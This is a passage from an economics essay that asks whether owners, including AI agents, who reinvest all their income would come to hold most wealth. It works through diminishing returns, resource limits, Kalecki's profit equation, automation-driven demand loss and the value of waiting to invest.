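For the other case, suppose that an agent with wealth W produces A·W^(1−β) a year, where A measures its productivity and β, between 0 and 1, measures how fast its return falls as it grows. At β = 0.5, each doubling of its wealth cuts its return by 29%. The agent stops growing when reinvestment only covers wear, or s·A·W^(1−β) = δW, which gives a final wealth of

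W* = (sA/δ)^(1/β)

This expression does not depend on the agent's starting wealth or on anything its rivals do. If two agents differ only in their reinvestment rates, the ratio of their final wealth is the ratio of those rates raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5, a pure reinvestor ends up 1.25², or about 1.56, times as rich as an agent with s = 0.8, and its share of their combined wealth settles at 61%.

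The limit weakens quickly if returns fall more slowly as wealth grows. At β = 0.1, where doubling wealth reduces the return by 7%, the pure reinvestor ends up about 9 times as rich. At β = 0.02 there is hardly any limit, and the pure reinvestor ends up about 70,000 times as rich.

A large owner can also avoid diminishing returns by dividing its fortune among several managers. Ten managers who each run a tenth of the money can earn what ten small investors would, provided that they don't compete for the same opportunities. If they do, they lower one another's returns, and dividing the fortune doesn't help. The obstacle is usually something the owner can't copy, such as the founder's judgement or a profitable niche with room for only one investor. Software that manages money is easy to copy, so for AI agents the niche is the more likely obstacle.

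### Evidence from funds and endowments

The best-known theory of how an investment fund's own returns diminish as it grows comes from Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*. Their model seeks to explain why funds that beat the market seldom keep doing so. Some managers are skilled, but each finds it harder to beat the market with more money. Investors put money into funds with good records, and those funds grow until their expected advantage is gone. As Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) explain in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, better managers end up with bigger funds, but investors can expect the same return from every fund. The details remain in dispute. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model treats funds incorrectly when they are not at their best size, and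 offers an alternative.

Even if Berk and Green are right, their mechanism doesn't cap a fortune. It removes a fund's advantage over a passive investment, such as an index fund that buys the whole market, but leaves the market's return. An owner who has run out of ideas for beating the market can put the rest of its money in an index fund. Once its return levels off at the market rate, further reinvestment raises its share of wealth just as in the simple arithmetic. In the formula above, by contrast, the return keeps falling towards zero as wealth grows.

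Larger endowments seem to earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that, between 1980 and 2010, returns on American university endowments rose with initial size, and the largest endowments earned unusually high returns. Piketty attributes this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments. The evidence covers one country over thirty years, and the institutions it compares all spend part of their money every year.

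Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep their better access to private firms under full automation. These firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Firms accept the costs of a stock-market listing partly to reach many small savers. If a few people owned nearly everything, reaching everyone else's savings would no longer be worth those costs. Advice will probably favour the rich too. Everyone with the same budget will be able to buy equally good AI advice, but a fund ten times as large probably doesn't need to spend ten times as much on it. But AI could also make it easier for small savers to pool their money, which would let them share in the economies of scale without giving up ownership.

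Returns that rise with size help whoever is already large, which may well be a spender. A spender with s = 0.8 needs a return of 25% to keep pace with a pure reinvestor that earns 20%. If the spender starts 99 times as rich, returns must rise by about 2.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in wealth to give it that return. If they rise more slowly than this, the pure reinvestor catches up and then benefits from the advantage of size.

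Returns therefore seem to diminish with an owner's own size for particular strategies and firms, but only weakly for whole fortunes. An owner that can invest anywhere mostly faces the diminishing returns common to all owners, which set in as total capital grows.

### Saving for descendants

Evolutionary economists have asked a similar question about families and arrived at a saving rate well below 1. Their answer uses the golden rule of saving, the rate that gives the highest consumption an economy can sustain forever. When capital is scarce, adding more raises output by more than the cost of its upkeep. Beyond some point, an extra machine produces less than its upkeep costs, and everyone has less to consume.

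In a Cobb–Douglas economy with constant technology and population, the golden-rule saving rate equals capital's share of income. If that share is one third, people who saved 80% of their income would consume only 46% as much in the long run as people who saved a third. People who saved everything would have a lot of capital but consume nothing. Ray's *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* discusses the Phelps–Koopmans theorem, which establishes that keeping capital permanently above the golden-rule level is inefficient.

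Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, asked which attitudes to work, saving and consumption natural selection would favour when population depends on resources. In their equilibrium, every agent has the preferences that maximise biological fitness, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. The survivors follow the golden rule, behaving as if they gave each later generation's wellbeing the same weight as their own.

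Maximal saving loses in this model because success is measured in descendants, who have to consume. A lineage that saves too little leaves its children poorly equipped, while one that saves too much maintains capital with resources that could have fed more children. In the argument about pure reinvestors, success is measured in wealth, so an owner that consumes nothing and has no children still gains a larger share. Both results can be correct, because thrifty trusts could take over the capital while families that follow the golden rule take over the population.

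The predictions fit actual families only loosely. In *Natural selection and saving*, Collins (2013) notes that people in developed Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires, although some Asian countries come closer and may exceed it. Hansson and Stuart's model implies that people discount the future at the long-run rate of population growth. Using European figures since 1500, they estimate that rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins notes that the upper end assumes preferences can evolve within a few centuries, which is fast for a biological trait. In a later model, from *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012), parents divide resources between their own survival and their offspring, and the young can be too impatient and the old too patient.

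For software, the distinction between descendants and wealth may disappear. A copy of an AI agent that earns more than its computing bill is an income-earning asset, so an agent that buys computing power for such copies is reinvesting. The golden-rule formula supports this, since the rate it gives rises towards 1 as capital's share of income does.

### Saver types in simulated economies

Hansson and Stuart solved for an equilibrium. Two later groups simulated how an economy might reach it, using households that follow simple rules and copy whoever seems to be doing well.

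In the model by Asano and colleagues, each household occasionally looks at its neighbours and adopts the saving rate of the one that currently consumes the most, with a small random error. If households do this often, the economy falls into a poverty trap, because a household that has just cut its saving can consume a lot for a while, and others copy it before its consumption falls. If they copy rarely, higher saving has time to raise a household's consumption. Average saving, weighted by income, then comes within 1% of the golden rule, which is 50% in this model.

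In the slow-copying economy, households divide into rich ones that save about 90% of their income and poor ones that save about 5%, with hardly any saving half. The same household belongs to each group at different times. When many are rich, capital is plentiful and its return is low, so the thrifty have little to consume. When one of them copies a poorer neighbour's low saving rate, its consumption jumps. Others see this and follow, until most of them are poor and the return on capital has recovered. No fortune lasts, because its owner eventually changes its saving rate, which is the leak that the Price equation describes.

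In *Saver types*, Varga and Vincze (2017) got a different result from a similar set-up. They modelled 200 households of three types. Prudent savers aimed for a target ratio of wealth to wages, "permanent-income" households spent what they expected to earn on average, and myopic households tried to match the biggest spender they knew. From time to time a household reconsidered its type, and under strong selection it nearly always chose the type with the best record of consumption. Varga and Vincze ran each setting 20 times for 5,000 simulated months.

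Under the strongest selection, only prudent savers remained, and they saved too much. Capital averaged 2.4 to 2.6 times the golden-rule level, and consumption was about a quarter below its golden-rule level. In single runs, capital ranged from 0.7 to 4.1 times the golden-rule level. Under almost no selection, all three types survived in roughly equal numbers, and average capital was within about a tenth of the golden-rule level.

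Households selected for high consumption ended up consuming less. Varga and Vincze conclude that the prudent savers harmed one another by being too cautious. Because households share the same diminishing returns, one that saves more raises its own income but lowers the return on everybody else's capital. The savings also raised wages, which benefited the spenders, and where spenders survived, they consumed more per head than the savers.

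In *Ants and crickets*, an earlier version with two types, Varga and Vincze (2015) likewise found that very strong selection eliminated the short-sighted crickets, even though average consumption was sometimes higher when there were many of them. Overaccumulation can therefore arise without anybody wanting wealth for its own sake. But selection in all these simulations works through imitation, which spreads habits without transferring property. Wages also protect everyone, so the simulations are poor guides to an economy without paid work.

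### Who gains from a fixed resource

Even under full automation, machines need land, energy and minerals. If the supply of one of these stays fixed while machines multiply, it becomes the scarce input, as labour is now. The return on machines then falls, and income shifts to the owners of the resource.

This shift is not automatic. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a fixed resource such as land, and a general-purpose input that people can either consume directly or turn into the automated good. In its simplest version, the total rent on the fixed resource is

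rent = k · (M − E)

where M is the total supply of the input, E is the amount that goes into the automated good, and k reflects how much people value the fixed resource. Suppose automation halves the price of the automated good. If people buy 1.5 times as much of it, E falls by a quarter, they have more left to bid for land, and rents rise. If they buy three times as much, E rises by half and rents fall.

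Even a physically fixed stock can lose its rent. In Song's simulations, the rent on a fixed stock of computing equipment fell from 64 units to almost nothing as productivity rose, because each machine did so much more that the stock no longer limited production. When the equipment put a hard limit on output, its rent rose from 446 to 607 units. So owning scarce chips may not keep someone rich for long, but owning a bottleneck that engineers can't work around could.

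Nobody saves in Song's model, so it doesn't show how a bottleneck affects pure reinvestors. Land, unlike machines, doesn't wear out, so a landowner can spend all the rent and still own the same land a century later. Land also gains value as returns on other investments fall. A plot that earns $1,000 a year is worth about $20,000 when investors can get 5% elsewhere, and about $100,000 when they can get only 1%. Pure reinvestors can buy land at these prices, but only from people who want to sell. If some owners never sell, their holdings limit everyone else's combined share, and that limit is low if the resource earns most of the economy's income.

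Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate that natural resources (fossil fuels, minerals, timber, crop land and pasture) currently earn less than 5% of global income. That share has shown no trend for half a century, although the world's population doubled. Including urban land would make the share much higher, but people pay for urban land mostly to be near other people.

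Trammell and Patel infer that the share may stay low for a long time after full automation, though they expect it to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives land and energy more weight, because AI can't operate without them. The steady 5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from an economy in which the supply of workers limited how much land and ore anyone could use. Eden and Kuruc themselves rely on future populations staying near the range seen in the past, and a robot workforce that doubles every year or two would quickly leave that range.

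### How soon limits would bind

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such a workforce could grow, using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. If robots replaced workers and production methods stayed as they were in 2017, physical output could double about once a year. Mineral scarcity wouldn't prevent this, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without noticeably slowing growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. If the economy stopped burning fossil fuels, output would take closer to two years to double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar estimate from the price of robots. Robots that cost about $100,000 each and work nearly around the clock could earn enough in six months to double their number.

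Energy is the tightest constraint in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. With present technology, solar power takes about 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace itself, longer than any other sector takes. Panels built to last one year instead of 25 might do so in days or weeks. The essay also estimates how much material such a system would need as it grew from today's 18 terawatts to 6,000, which is what panels covering all of the world's land would produce.

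The table combines its copper figures with the earlier example, in which a pure reinvestor starts with 1% of all wealth and everyone else reinvests 80% of net income. It assumes that wealth grows at the same rate as power use and that returns stay constant until the limit.

| Power use | Growth from today | Copper needed, million tonnes | Pure reinvestor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 TW (today) | 1× | 16 | 1.0% |
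| 100 TW | 5.6× | 88 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 TW | 56× | 884 | 2.7% |
| 6,000 TW (all land) | 333× | 5,269 | 4.1% |

Known copper reserves are 980 million tonnes, so copper might run short before land does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes about six times as much copper per watt, which would bring that shortage much closer. Engineers would presumably look for substitutes.

A pure reinvestor would thus own about 4% of everything by the time the panels covered every field. Reaching half would take a 190-million-fold expansion, which would not fit on Earth. Even if each unit of energy supported a thousand times as much wealth, the share at the limit would be only about 19%. The rivals' behaviour matters more. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months, and against rivals growing at that pace the pure reinvestor would reach 28% within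 the same 333-fold expansion.

At one doubling a year, a 333-fold expansion takes less than nine years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, consider a slower case, in which AI raises the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. The same expansion would then take about 42 years instead of 197. All these dates are rough, and some economic models of automation don't address resource limits. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI's effects on growth, leaves resource bottlenecks to future work and notes that they could substantially change how fast AI spreads.

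At the limit, diminishing returns affect all owners alike, and only rivals who let their capital wear out keep falling behind. Growth could resume in space. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that the speed of light is the final constraint there, because it limits how fast an expanding civilisation can reach new stars. The volume within reach then grows at most with the cube of time. If wealth grew in proportion to that volume, the pure reinvestor's wealth would still rise relative to that of an owner with s = 0.8, but only by a factor of about four to six each time the expansion became ten times as old.

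## Whether investment needs consumers to stay profitable

Machine-tool makers sell to car makers, and car makers sell to drivers. If every owner reinvests all its income, nobody buys the cars. Car makers then stop ordering machine tools, and the reinvestors' investments stop earning returns. The machines could earn as much as before if somebody bought what they make. This objection therefore differs from ordinary diminishing returns, in which capital earns less because there is so much of it.

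### Profits as the result of spending

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, worked out where profits come from in a closed economy, meaning one without government or foreign trade. Workers in it spend everything they earn, and firms sell everything they make. Kalecki divided production into three departments, which make investment goods, consumer goods for owners and consumer goods for workers. The third department's own workers buy goods worth their wages. Workers from the other two departments buy the rest, so the third department's profit equals the wages that the other two pay. Adding the profits of those two departments to both sides gives

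P = I + C

where P is total profit before subtracting wear, I is investment, including replacements, and C is what owners consume.

The equation alone doesn't show which side causes the other. Kalecki argued that owners' spending causes profits, because they can decide how much to invest and consume next year but not how much they will sell.

Suppose wages take 60% of sales in every department, and owners start by investing 20 and consuming 20. They then give up consumption.

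| | Investment | Owners' consumption | Profits | Wages | National income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Consumption stops, investment stays the same | 20 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Consumption stops, investment rises to match | 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If investment stays the same, the economy shrinks by half. The owners now save all their profits instead of half, but they still save only 20 because their profits have halved. Economists call this the paradox of thrift. When everyone tries to save more, incomes fall until total saving is no higher than before.

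If owners spend less on luxuries and investment rises by the same amount, profits end up as high as before, so profits do not depend on owners buying luxuries. If the economy were also fully automated, there would be almost no wages, and investors would make nearly all their sales to one another. Under the equation, profits could continue as long as investors kept placing orders.

### Machines that make machines

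Economists already disagreed before the First World War about whether such an economy could last. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist from the Russian Empire, argued that production could keep growing while consumption shrank, as long as the branches of industry grew in the right proportions. He imagined an economy in which machines had replaced every worker but one, who tended machines that made more machines.

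In her 1913 book *The Accumulation of Capital*, the Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg asked who would buy the growing output. She thought it absurd that capitalists would build machines merely so that others could build more. In Kalecki's account, she held that capitalism can't keep growing without "external markets", such as poorer countries, peasant farmers and government purchases.

Kalecki thought Luxemburg was wrong to treat capitalists as a single investor who holds back because the class as a whole has no market for its surplus. Real capitalists invest separately, and one firm's orders are another firm's sales. But he valued her scepticism, because nothing guarantees those orders. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) brings their views closer by presenting Luxemburg as a theorist of too little investment, not too little consumption.

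John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first presented in 1932, settled the logical question. In his model, firms make goods out of other goods, and doubling all inputs doubles the output. Labour and natural resources are unlimited. Workers' necessities count as inputs, and all income beyond them is reinvested. He proved that such an economy always has a state of balanced growth, in which every branch expands at the same rate. In that state the interest rate equals the growth rate, and technology alone determines both.

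Suppose 5 robots and 5 solar panels can make either 12 robots or 12 panels in a year, and wear out in the process. One firm makes robots and another makes panels. Together they use up 10 of each and end the year with 12 of each. To grow by 20%, each firm needs 6 robots and 6 panels for the next year, so the robot maker keeps 6 robots and trades the other 6 for 6 of the panel maker's panels. The two firms use everything they make, and both earn 20% on their equipment even though nobody consumes anything.

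Tugan-Baranovsky was therefore right that machines can profitably go on making machines, if resources are unlimited. Consumption isn't an obstacle either. Morishima (1960), in *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models*, added it to the model and found that balanced growth was still possible. With owners who consume part of their profits, as HET Website's *Von Neumann System* shows, the equality between interest and growth becomes

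r = g / s

where r is the return, g is the growth rate of the economy and s is the owners' reinvestment rate.

Von Neumann would use this formula to get growth from the return, and Kalecki would use it to get the return from growth. If technology fixes the return at 20%, owners who reinvest 80% of their income get growth of 16%, and those who reinvest all of it get 20%. If investment plans fix growth at 16%, owners who switch from reinvesting 80% to reinvesting everything see their return fall from 20% to 16%. The first reading suits an economy where all saving turns into new machines, and the second suits one where owners save but don't order more machines.

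### Why owners may hold back

Von Neumann proved that balanced growth is possible, but he didn't explain how separate owners would arrive at it. He noted that "we have eliminated all monetary complications". Suppose each firm in the robot example doubts that the other will expand, and so plans to produce only as much as last year. Together they need only 10 robots and 10 panels, so 2 of each go unsold, and both firms conclude that they were right to be careful. If both had expected growth and planned to expand, they would have bought the remaining robots and panels, and that expectation would also have proved correct.

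Kalecki describes how such caution can lead to more caution. Suppose capital grows by 5% a year and another 5% wears out, so investment equals 10% of capital. If owners become nervous and plan for growth of 4%, investment falls to 9% of capital, total sales fall by a tenth relative to capital, and machines stand idle. Owners with idle machines then have a reason to cut investment again. Kalecki saw no reason why investment must recover, though many economists treat such a fall as the downturn of a business cycle. Investment could settle at the level that only replaces worn-out machines, which in this example would leave sales at half their former level relative to capital. He added that nobody had a good theory of what determines investment in the long run.

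Economists still disagree about how long such a shortage can last. Mainstream growth models mostly assume that interest rates and prices adjust until investment matches saving. *The principle of effective demand* (Hein, 2015) identifies the opposite view, that demand matters in the long run as well as the short run, as the core of heterodox macroeconomics.

What savers buy also matters. The evolutionary biologist Joanna Masel points out in *How Your Savings Plan Fuels an Arms Race on Wall Street* that someone who buys shares on the stock market usually buys them from another investor. If that investor spends the money on a holiday, the buyer's savings haven't paid for anything to be built. In 2016, she observed that interest rates had been close to zero for years while many companies held cash that they didn't know how to use.

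That was a fair description of 2016, but AI has since given companies plenty to spend on. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026) puts AI capital spending at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP. A pure reinvestor who orders data centres supports other people's profits as much as a spender who orders yachts for the same amount. A reinvestor who buys only existing shares supports those profits only if the sellers spend the money.

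### Who loses when demand falls

Suppose owners A and B each make half of all sales. A invests 20 and consumes nothing, while B invests 10 and consumes 10. Total profits are 40, so each earns 20. Ignoring depreciation, A's wealth grows by 20 and B's by 10.

Now B stops consuming but doesn't invest more. Total profits fall to 30, and each owner earns 15. A has already ordered machines for 20 and has to borrow the missing 5 from B. Each owner's wealth grows by 15, so B has gained 5 at A's expense, and their combined wealth still grows by 30. If wages take 60% of sales, workers' income falls from 60 to 45.

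Masel calls this kind of saving a relative contest, in which savers compete for larger shares of a fixed total. An individual owner gains by entering it. B keeps everything it stops consuming and bears only half of the resulting loss of profits. With 100 equal owners, it would bear a hundredth. A shortage of demand therefore doesn't push the reinvestment rate at which an owner grows fastest below 1, because the loss falls mostly on others.

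Weak consumer demand slows reinvestors down because it lowers everyone's return. If the return dropped from 20% to 10% and stayed there, a pure reinvestor with 1% of all wealth would take 230 years instead of 115 to catch up with an owner who holds the rest and reinvests 80% of its returns. But weak demand doesn't cap the reinvestor's share. As that share grows, the reinvestor bears more of the loss its own saving causes, so it has more reason to turn its savings into new machines. A sole owner would earn exactly what it spent on investment and consumption, and wouldn't have to guess anyone else's plans.

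Workers suffer most in a downturn, because they lose wages and usually have few assets to fall back on. They may also lose their jobs permanently. *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (Rosalsky, 2026) reports research on past recessions suggesting that downturns speed up automation.

An owner's reinvestment rate may matter less than what they own and owe. When investment replaces luxury spending in Kalecki's economy, makers of investment goods double their sales from 20 to 40, while makers of luxuries lose all of theirs. This shift can ruin a thrifty hotel owner while enriching an extravagant owner of chip factories. Owners who borrowed to build, as A did, are also at risk, because they still have to pay for machines they ordered in better times.

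### Automation that removes customers

Recent work on AI gives the old objection a new form, in which firms destroy demand by replacing workers who are also their customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents the best-known model. In it, identical firms sell to the same market, where their workers spend part of their wages. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

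Suppose there are ten firms, a task costs 100 in wages or 60 with AI, workers spend half their wages on these firms' products, and workers who lose their jobs find no other income. A firm that automates one task saves 40. This reduces the ten firms' total sales by 50, but the firm's own sales by only 5. It gains 35, so it automates regardless of what the others do. If all ten firms automate one task each, each saves 40 but loses 50 in sales, and ends up 10 worse off than if none had automated. John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, sees this as an example of Marx's idea that competition forces capitalists to undermine the system they depend on.

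Much like pure reinvestors, owners in the basic model buy nothing from these firms. The problem would disappear if they spent enough of their profits at these firms, but in this example they would have to spend 125% of the cost saving, which is impossible. Falling wages and retraining only reduce the problem. Among the policies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider, only a tax on each automated task removes it completely.

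The model has one sector and one period, so it leaves out where the money goes next, which Kalecki's equation accounts for. In a closed economy where workers spend all their wages, automation lowers wages and sales by the same amount, so total profits change only if investment or owners' consumption does. The ten firms lose 10 per task, and the businesses where workers spent the other half of their wages lose 50. The AI supplier gains 60 if it has no costs of its own. The apparent loss to all owners is then a transfer from firms that sell to workers to firms that sell AI.

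The danger is that the losers will cut their investment before the winners increase theirs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose testing their theory by checking whether profits fall while firms lay off large numbers of people. They say layoffs haven't yet reached the scale the test requires.

Investors had a similar argument in February 2026, when an essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah imagined an AI-driven crisis in 2028. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as speculative fiction that held Wall Street's attention for a week. Citadel Securities replied that output can't surge while demand collapses, because national accounts match output with consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. That is true, but output and demand can also fall together, as they do when owners stop consuming and don't invest more. Citadel's better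 argument is that a lasting collapse requires wages to fall without any offsetting rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, discusses an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists that shows how large that offset might have to be. In it, AI makes GDP 32.4% higher by 2030 while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%. Total labour income hardly changes, because the growth in GDP makes up for the smaller share. But capital income rises from 40% of what GDP would have been without AI to about 73%. If Kalecki's equation held exactly, owners' combined investment and consumption would have to be about 80% higher than without AI, so anyone who expects this scenario should also expect an enormous investment boom, much more luxury consumption, or both.

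*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies the opposite danger, that an automating economy will save too little. Workers' savings help pay for automation, which may then reduce the wages those savings come from. The economy reaches what the paper calls "breakaway" when savings from capital and AI labour alone can pay for further automation. More automation can bring this point closer even if it lowers total output, because it shifts income towards the owners of AI.

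Suppose further automation costs 30 a year, and capital and AI labour earn 40 a year. If their owners save half of this, they supply 20 and workers have to supply the other 10. If the owners save three quarters, they supply the full 30 and the economy has reached breakaway. Pure reinvestors would try to save all 40, which is 10 more than the automation costs. By Kalecki's equation, their profits would fall by 10 unless somebody found another use for the extra savings.

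## Obsolescence and the gains from waiting

A pure reinvestor can lend its income for a year, collect interest, and then buy next year's machines instead of buying this year's right away. When technology improves quickly, an owner who waits can end up with more capital than one who buys at once.

This argument is about when to invest and doesn't favor consumption. An owner that keeps its income in short-term bonds until chips get cheaper still has a reinvestment rate of 1, because bonds earn income too. An owner that spends the money on a yacht can't use it to buy the cheaper chips later. Not everyone can wait at once, though, because somebody has to borrow what the others lend. And as in Kalecki's economy, machine makers earn nothing if all their customers wait.

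### When a late start finishes first

Astronomers run simulations that can occupy a computer for years. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked whether to start such a job immediately or wait for a faster computer. They assumed that the computing power available for a fixed budget doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. Let C be the number of months the job would take on today's computer, w the number of months the astronomer waits before buying one, and T the doubling time. The job is finished after

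w + C · 2^(−w/T)

months. An extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term and cuts the second by a fraction ln 2 / T, or about 4%. The total is smallest where the two effects cancel, which is where

C · 2^(−w/T) = T / ln 2

The left-hand side is how long the job would take on a computer bought after w months. So the astronomer should wait until the job would take T / ln 2, about 26 months, on a new computer, and then start. If it would take less than that today, the astronomer should start now.

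A job that would take 41.2 months if started today should start in a year. It would then run for 26 months and finish 3.25 months earlier than if it had started immediately. Longer jobs gain more from waiting. One that would take 100 months if started today should start after 35 months, and would finish in month 61.

In 2006 Andrew Kennedy applied similar reasoning to interstellar travel, where a faster probe launched later might overtake one launched today. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) explains that if speeds grow exponentially, the waiting time plus the travel time has a minimum, so there is a best date to launch. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) discusses the more pessimistic idea that a later probe will always arrive first, and concludes that later probes will eventually stop overtaking earlier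 ones.

The waiting rule depends on an accurate forecast of hardware progress. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same calculation, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The rule also suits a computation that is worthless until it finishes. If a chip can be rented out, it earns money from the first day, and a buyer who waits gives up that income.

### What a machine has to earn

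To compare the income with the fall in price, economists use the user cost of capital, which is the cost of using an asset for a given period. Doms, Dunn and colleagues (2004), in *How Fast do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, explain its parts. Leaving out taxes, the yearly user cost is

p · (i + δ + f)

where p is the price of the asset, i is the interest rate, δ is the share of its value that it loses through wear and ageing, and f is the expected yearly fall in the price of new assets of the same quality. An asset that earns less than this is a worse investment than lending the money.

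In their example, a $1,000 personal computer loses 45% of its value in a year. Better new computers account for 25 percentage points of this and ageing for the other 20. At an interest rate of 5%, the computer has to earn $500 in its first year to be worth buying. Even the ageing is mostly a kind of obsolescence, because a computer that works as well as ever may not run the latest software. Actual computers lost value slightly faster. Doms and colleagues estimated from nearly 13,000 prices of used models between 1985 and 2002 that a computer lost about half its remaining value each year.

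Suppose a chip costs $10,000 and loses 30% of its value a year, entirely because new chips get cheaper. At 5% interest, its user cost is $3,500. The table compares an owner who buys the chip now with one who keeps $10,000 in bonds for a year. The numbers in brackets show how many chips each could own at the price after a year, $7,000.

| Chip's earnings after running costs | Wealth after a year if the owner buys now | Wealth after a year if the owner waits |
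|---|---|---|
| $3,200 | $10,200 (1.46 chips) | $10,500 (1.50 chips) |
| $3,500 | $10,500 (1.50 chips) | $10,500 (1.50 chips) |
| $5,500 | $12,500 (1.79 chips) | $10,500 (1.50 chips) |

In the top row, a pure reinvestor that buys at once grows by only 2%. An owner that holds bonds and spends a fifth of the interest grows by 4%, so here the spender gains on the reinvestor. But a pure reinvestor that holds bonds grows by 5%, faster than either. Obsolescence slows the growth of owners that buy too early, but an owner still grows fastest at a reinvestment rate of 1.

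The gains from waiting also tend to disappear when many people wait. If owners stop buying chips, fewer come into use, and customers bid up the rent on the existing ones. Doms and colleagues note that in a competitive rental market, the rent equals the user cost, which is shown in the middle row of the table. Waiting is then profitable only for owners who predict prices better than the market.

### Waiting for information

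Uncertainty can make waiting worthwhile even if nobody expects prices to fall. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

The expected income from a factory built today is worth $1,100, so building it yields an expected profit of $300. The usual textbook rule is to invest whenever the expected profit is positive, but the firm can do better by waiting a year and building only if the price rises. Half the time, it then pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650, and otherwise it pays nothing. In today's money that plan is worth $386, $86 more than building now. The firm gives up a year's sales but avoids paying $800 for a factory that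 turns out to be worth $550. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would matter more and the firm should build at once.

The firm in effect owns an option, and it uses the option up when it invests. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to do so if a project's value changes randomly all the time, and Dixit and Pindyck later made the approach the subject of a 1994 book. In Pindyck's version, the firm should wait until the project is worth b / (b − 1) times its cost, where

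b = 1/2 − (r − d)/σ² + √[((r − d)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

Here r is the interest rate, σ measures how much the project's value varies from year to year, and d is the yearly income the firm forgoes by waiting, as a share of the project's value. If r and d are both 4% and σ is 20%, b is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Raising σ to 30% increases that multiple to about 2.8.

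The multiple is much lower for projects that pay well. If d is 20% instead of 4%, and σ is still 20%, the firm should invest as soon as the project is worth 1.12 times its cost. Very fast growth would therefore weaken this argument for delay, unless it also made the future much harder to predict.

The option to wait has value only because the investment is hard to undo. McDonald and Siegel point out that if a firm could always get its money back, it would gain nothing by waiting for news. But a fall in prices hurts even an owner who can resell the asset on any day.

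Firms may also wait for a better technology. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys economic models of this choice. In one, by Balcer and Lippman, the announcement of a new discovery can alone lead firms to delay buying what is already on sale. In *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998), both the arrival dates and the size of future improvements are uncertain, and a firm that can adopt only once waits for a better technology than the textbook rule would require. Hoppe reports that Doraszelski later found the same for a firm that can switch a limited number of times.

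Some firms wait for a competitor to test a technology first. In a model by Mariotti, the first adopter reveals to everybody how good the technology is, so each firm would rather go second, and the technology may never be adopted.

In practice, firms can take many years to adopt a new technology. Engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, in 1949. The first big American producer adopted it in 1964, and by 1980 it made up 80% of the country's steel capacity. Doraszelski suggests that firms were waiting for the furnace to improve, though complacent management could also explain a fifteen-year delay.

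### Why owners buy anyway

An owner who waits may lose the market to a rival. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year. If one buys a new machine, it earns 16 and its rival's earnings fall to 7. If both buy, each earns 12. The machine gets cheaper every year, so both firms would like to delay buying it, but each would also like to buy just before the other does.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analyze two firms that can't commit to a date for adopting a new technology. The threat of pre-emption brings the first purchase forward until the leader does no better than the follower. If the gain from moving first is small, both firms may instead wait and adopt late. With more than two firms, the payoffs aren't always equal.

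A race of this kind makes a pure reinvestor buy early but doesn't necessarily make it richer than its rival, because the high price of early machines uses up the gain from being first. Hoppe also describes the opposite case, in which quality keeps improving and the firm that enters later benefits from a better product.

Firms also learn by using a technology, so a firm that waits for a better machine may not know how to run it. But in a model by Jovanovic and Lach, starting early can tie a firm to an old technology, because experience lowers its production costs and makes switching to something newer less attractive. Technological improvement also depends partly on sales. If every customer waited for cheaper chips, chipmakers would have less money to develop them.

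Waiting is most attractive when no rival can take the opportunity in the meantime and the asset either earns little compared with how fast its price falls, or has an uncertain future and would be hard to resell. Buying immediately is better when the asset earns well above its user cost, or when the market has room for only one firm.

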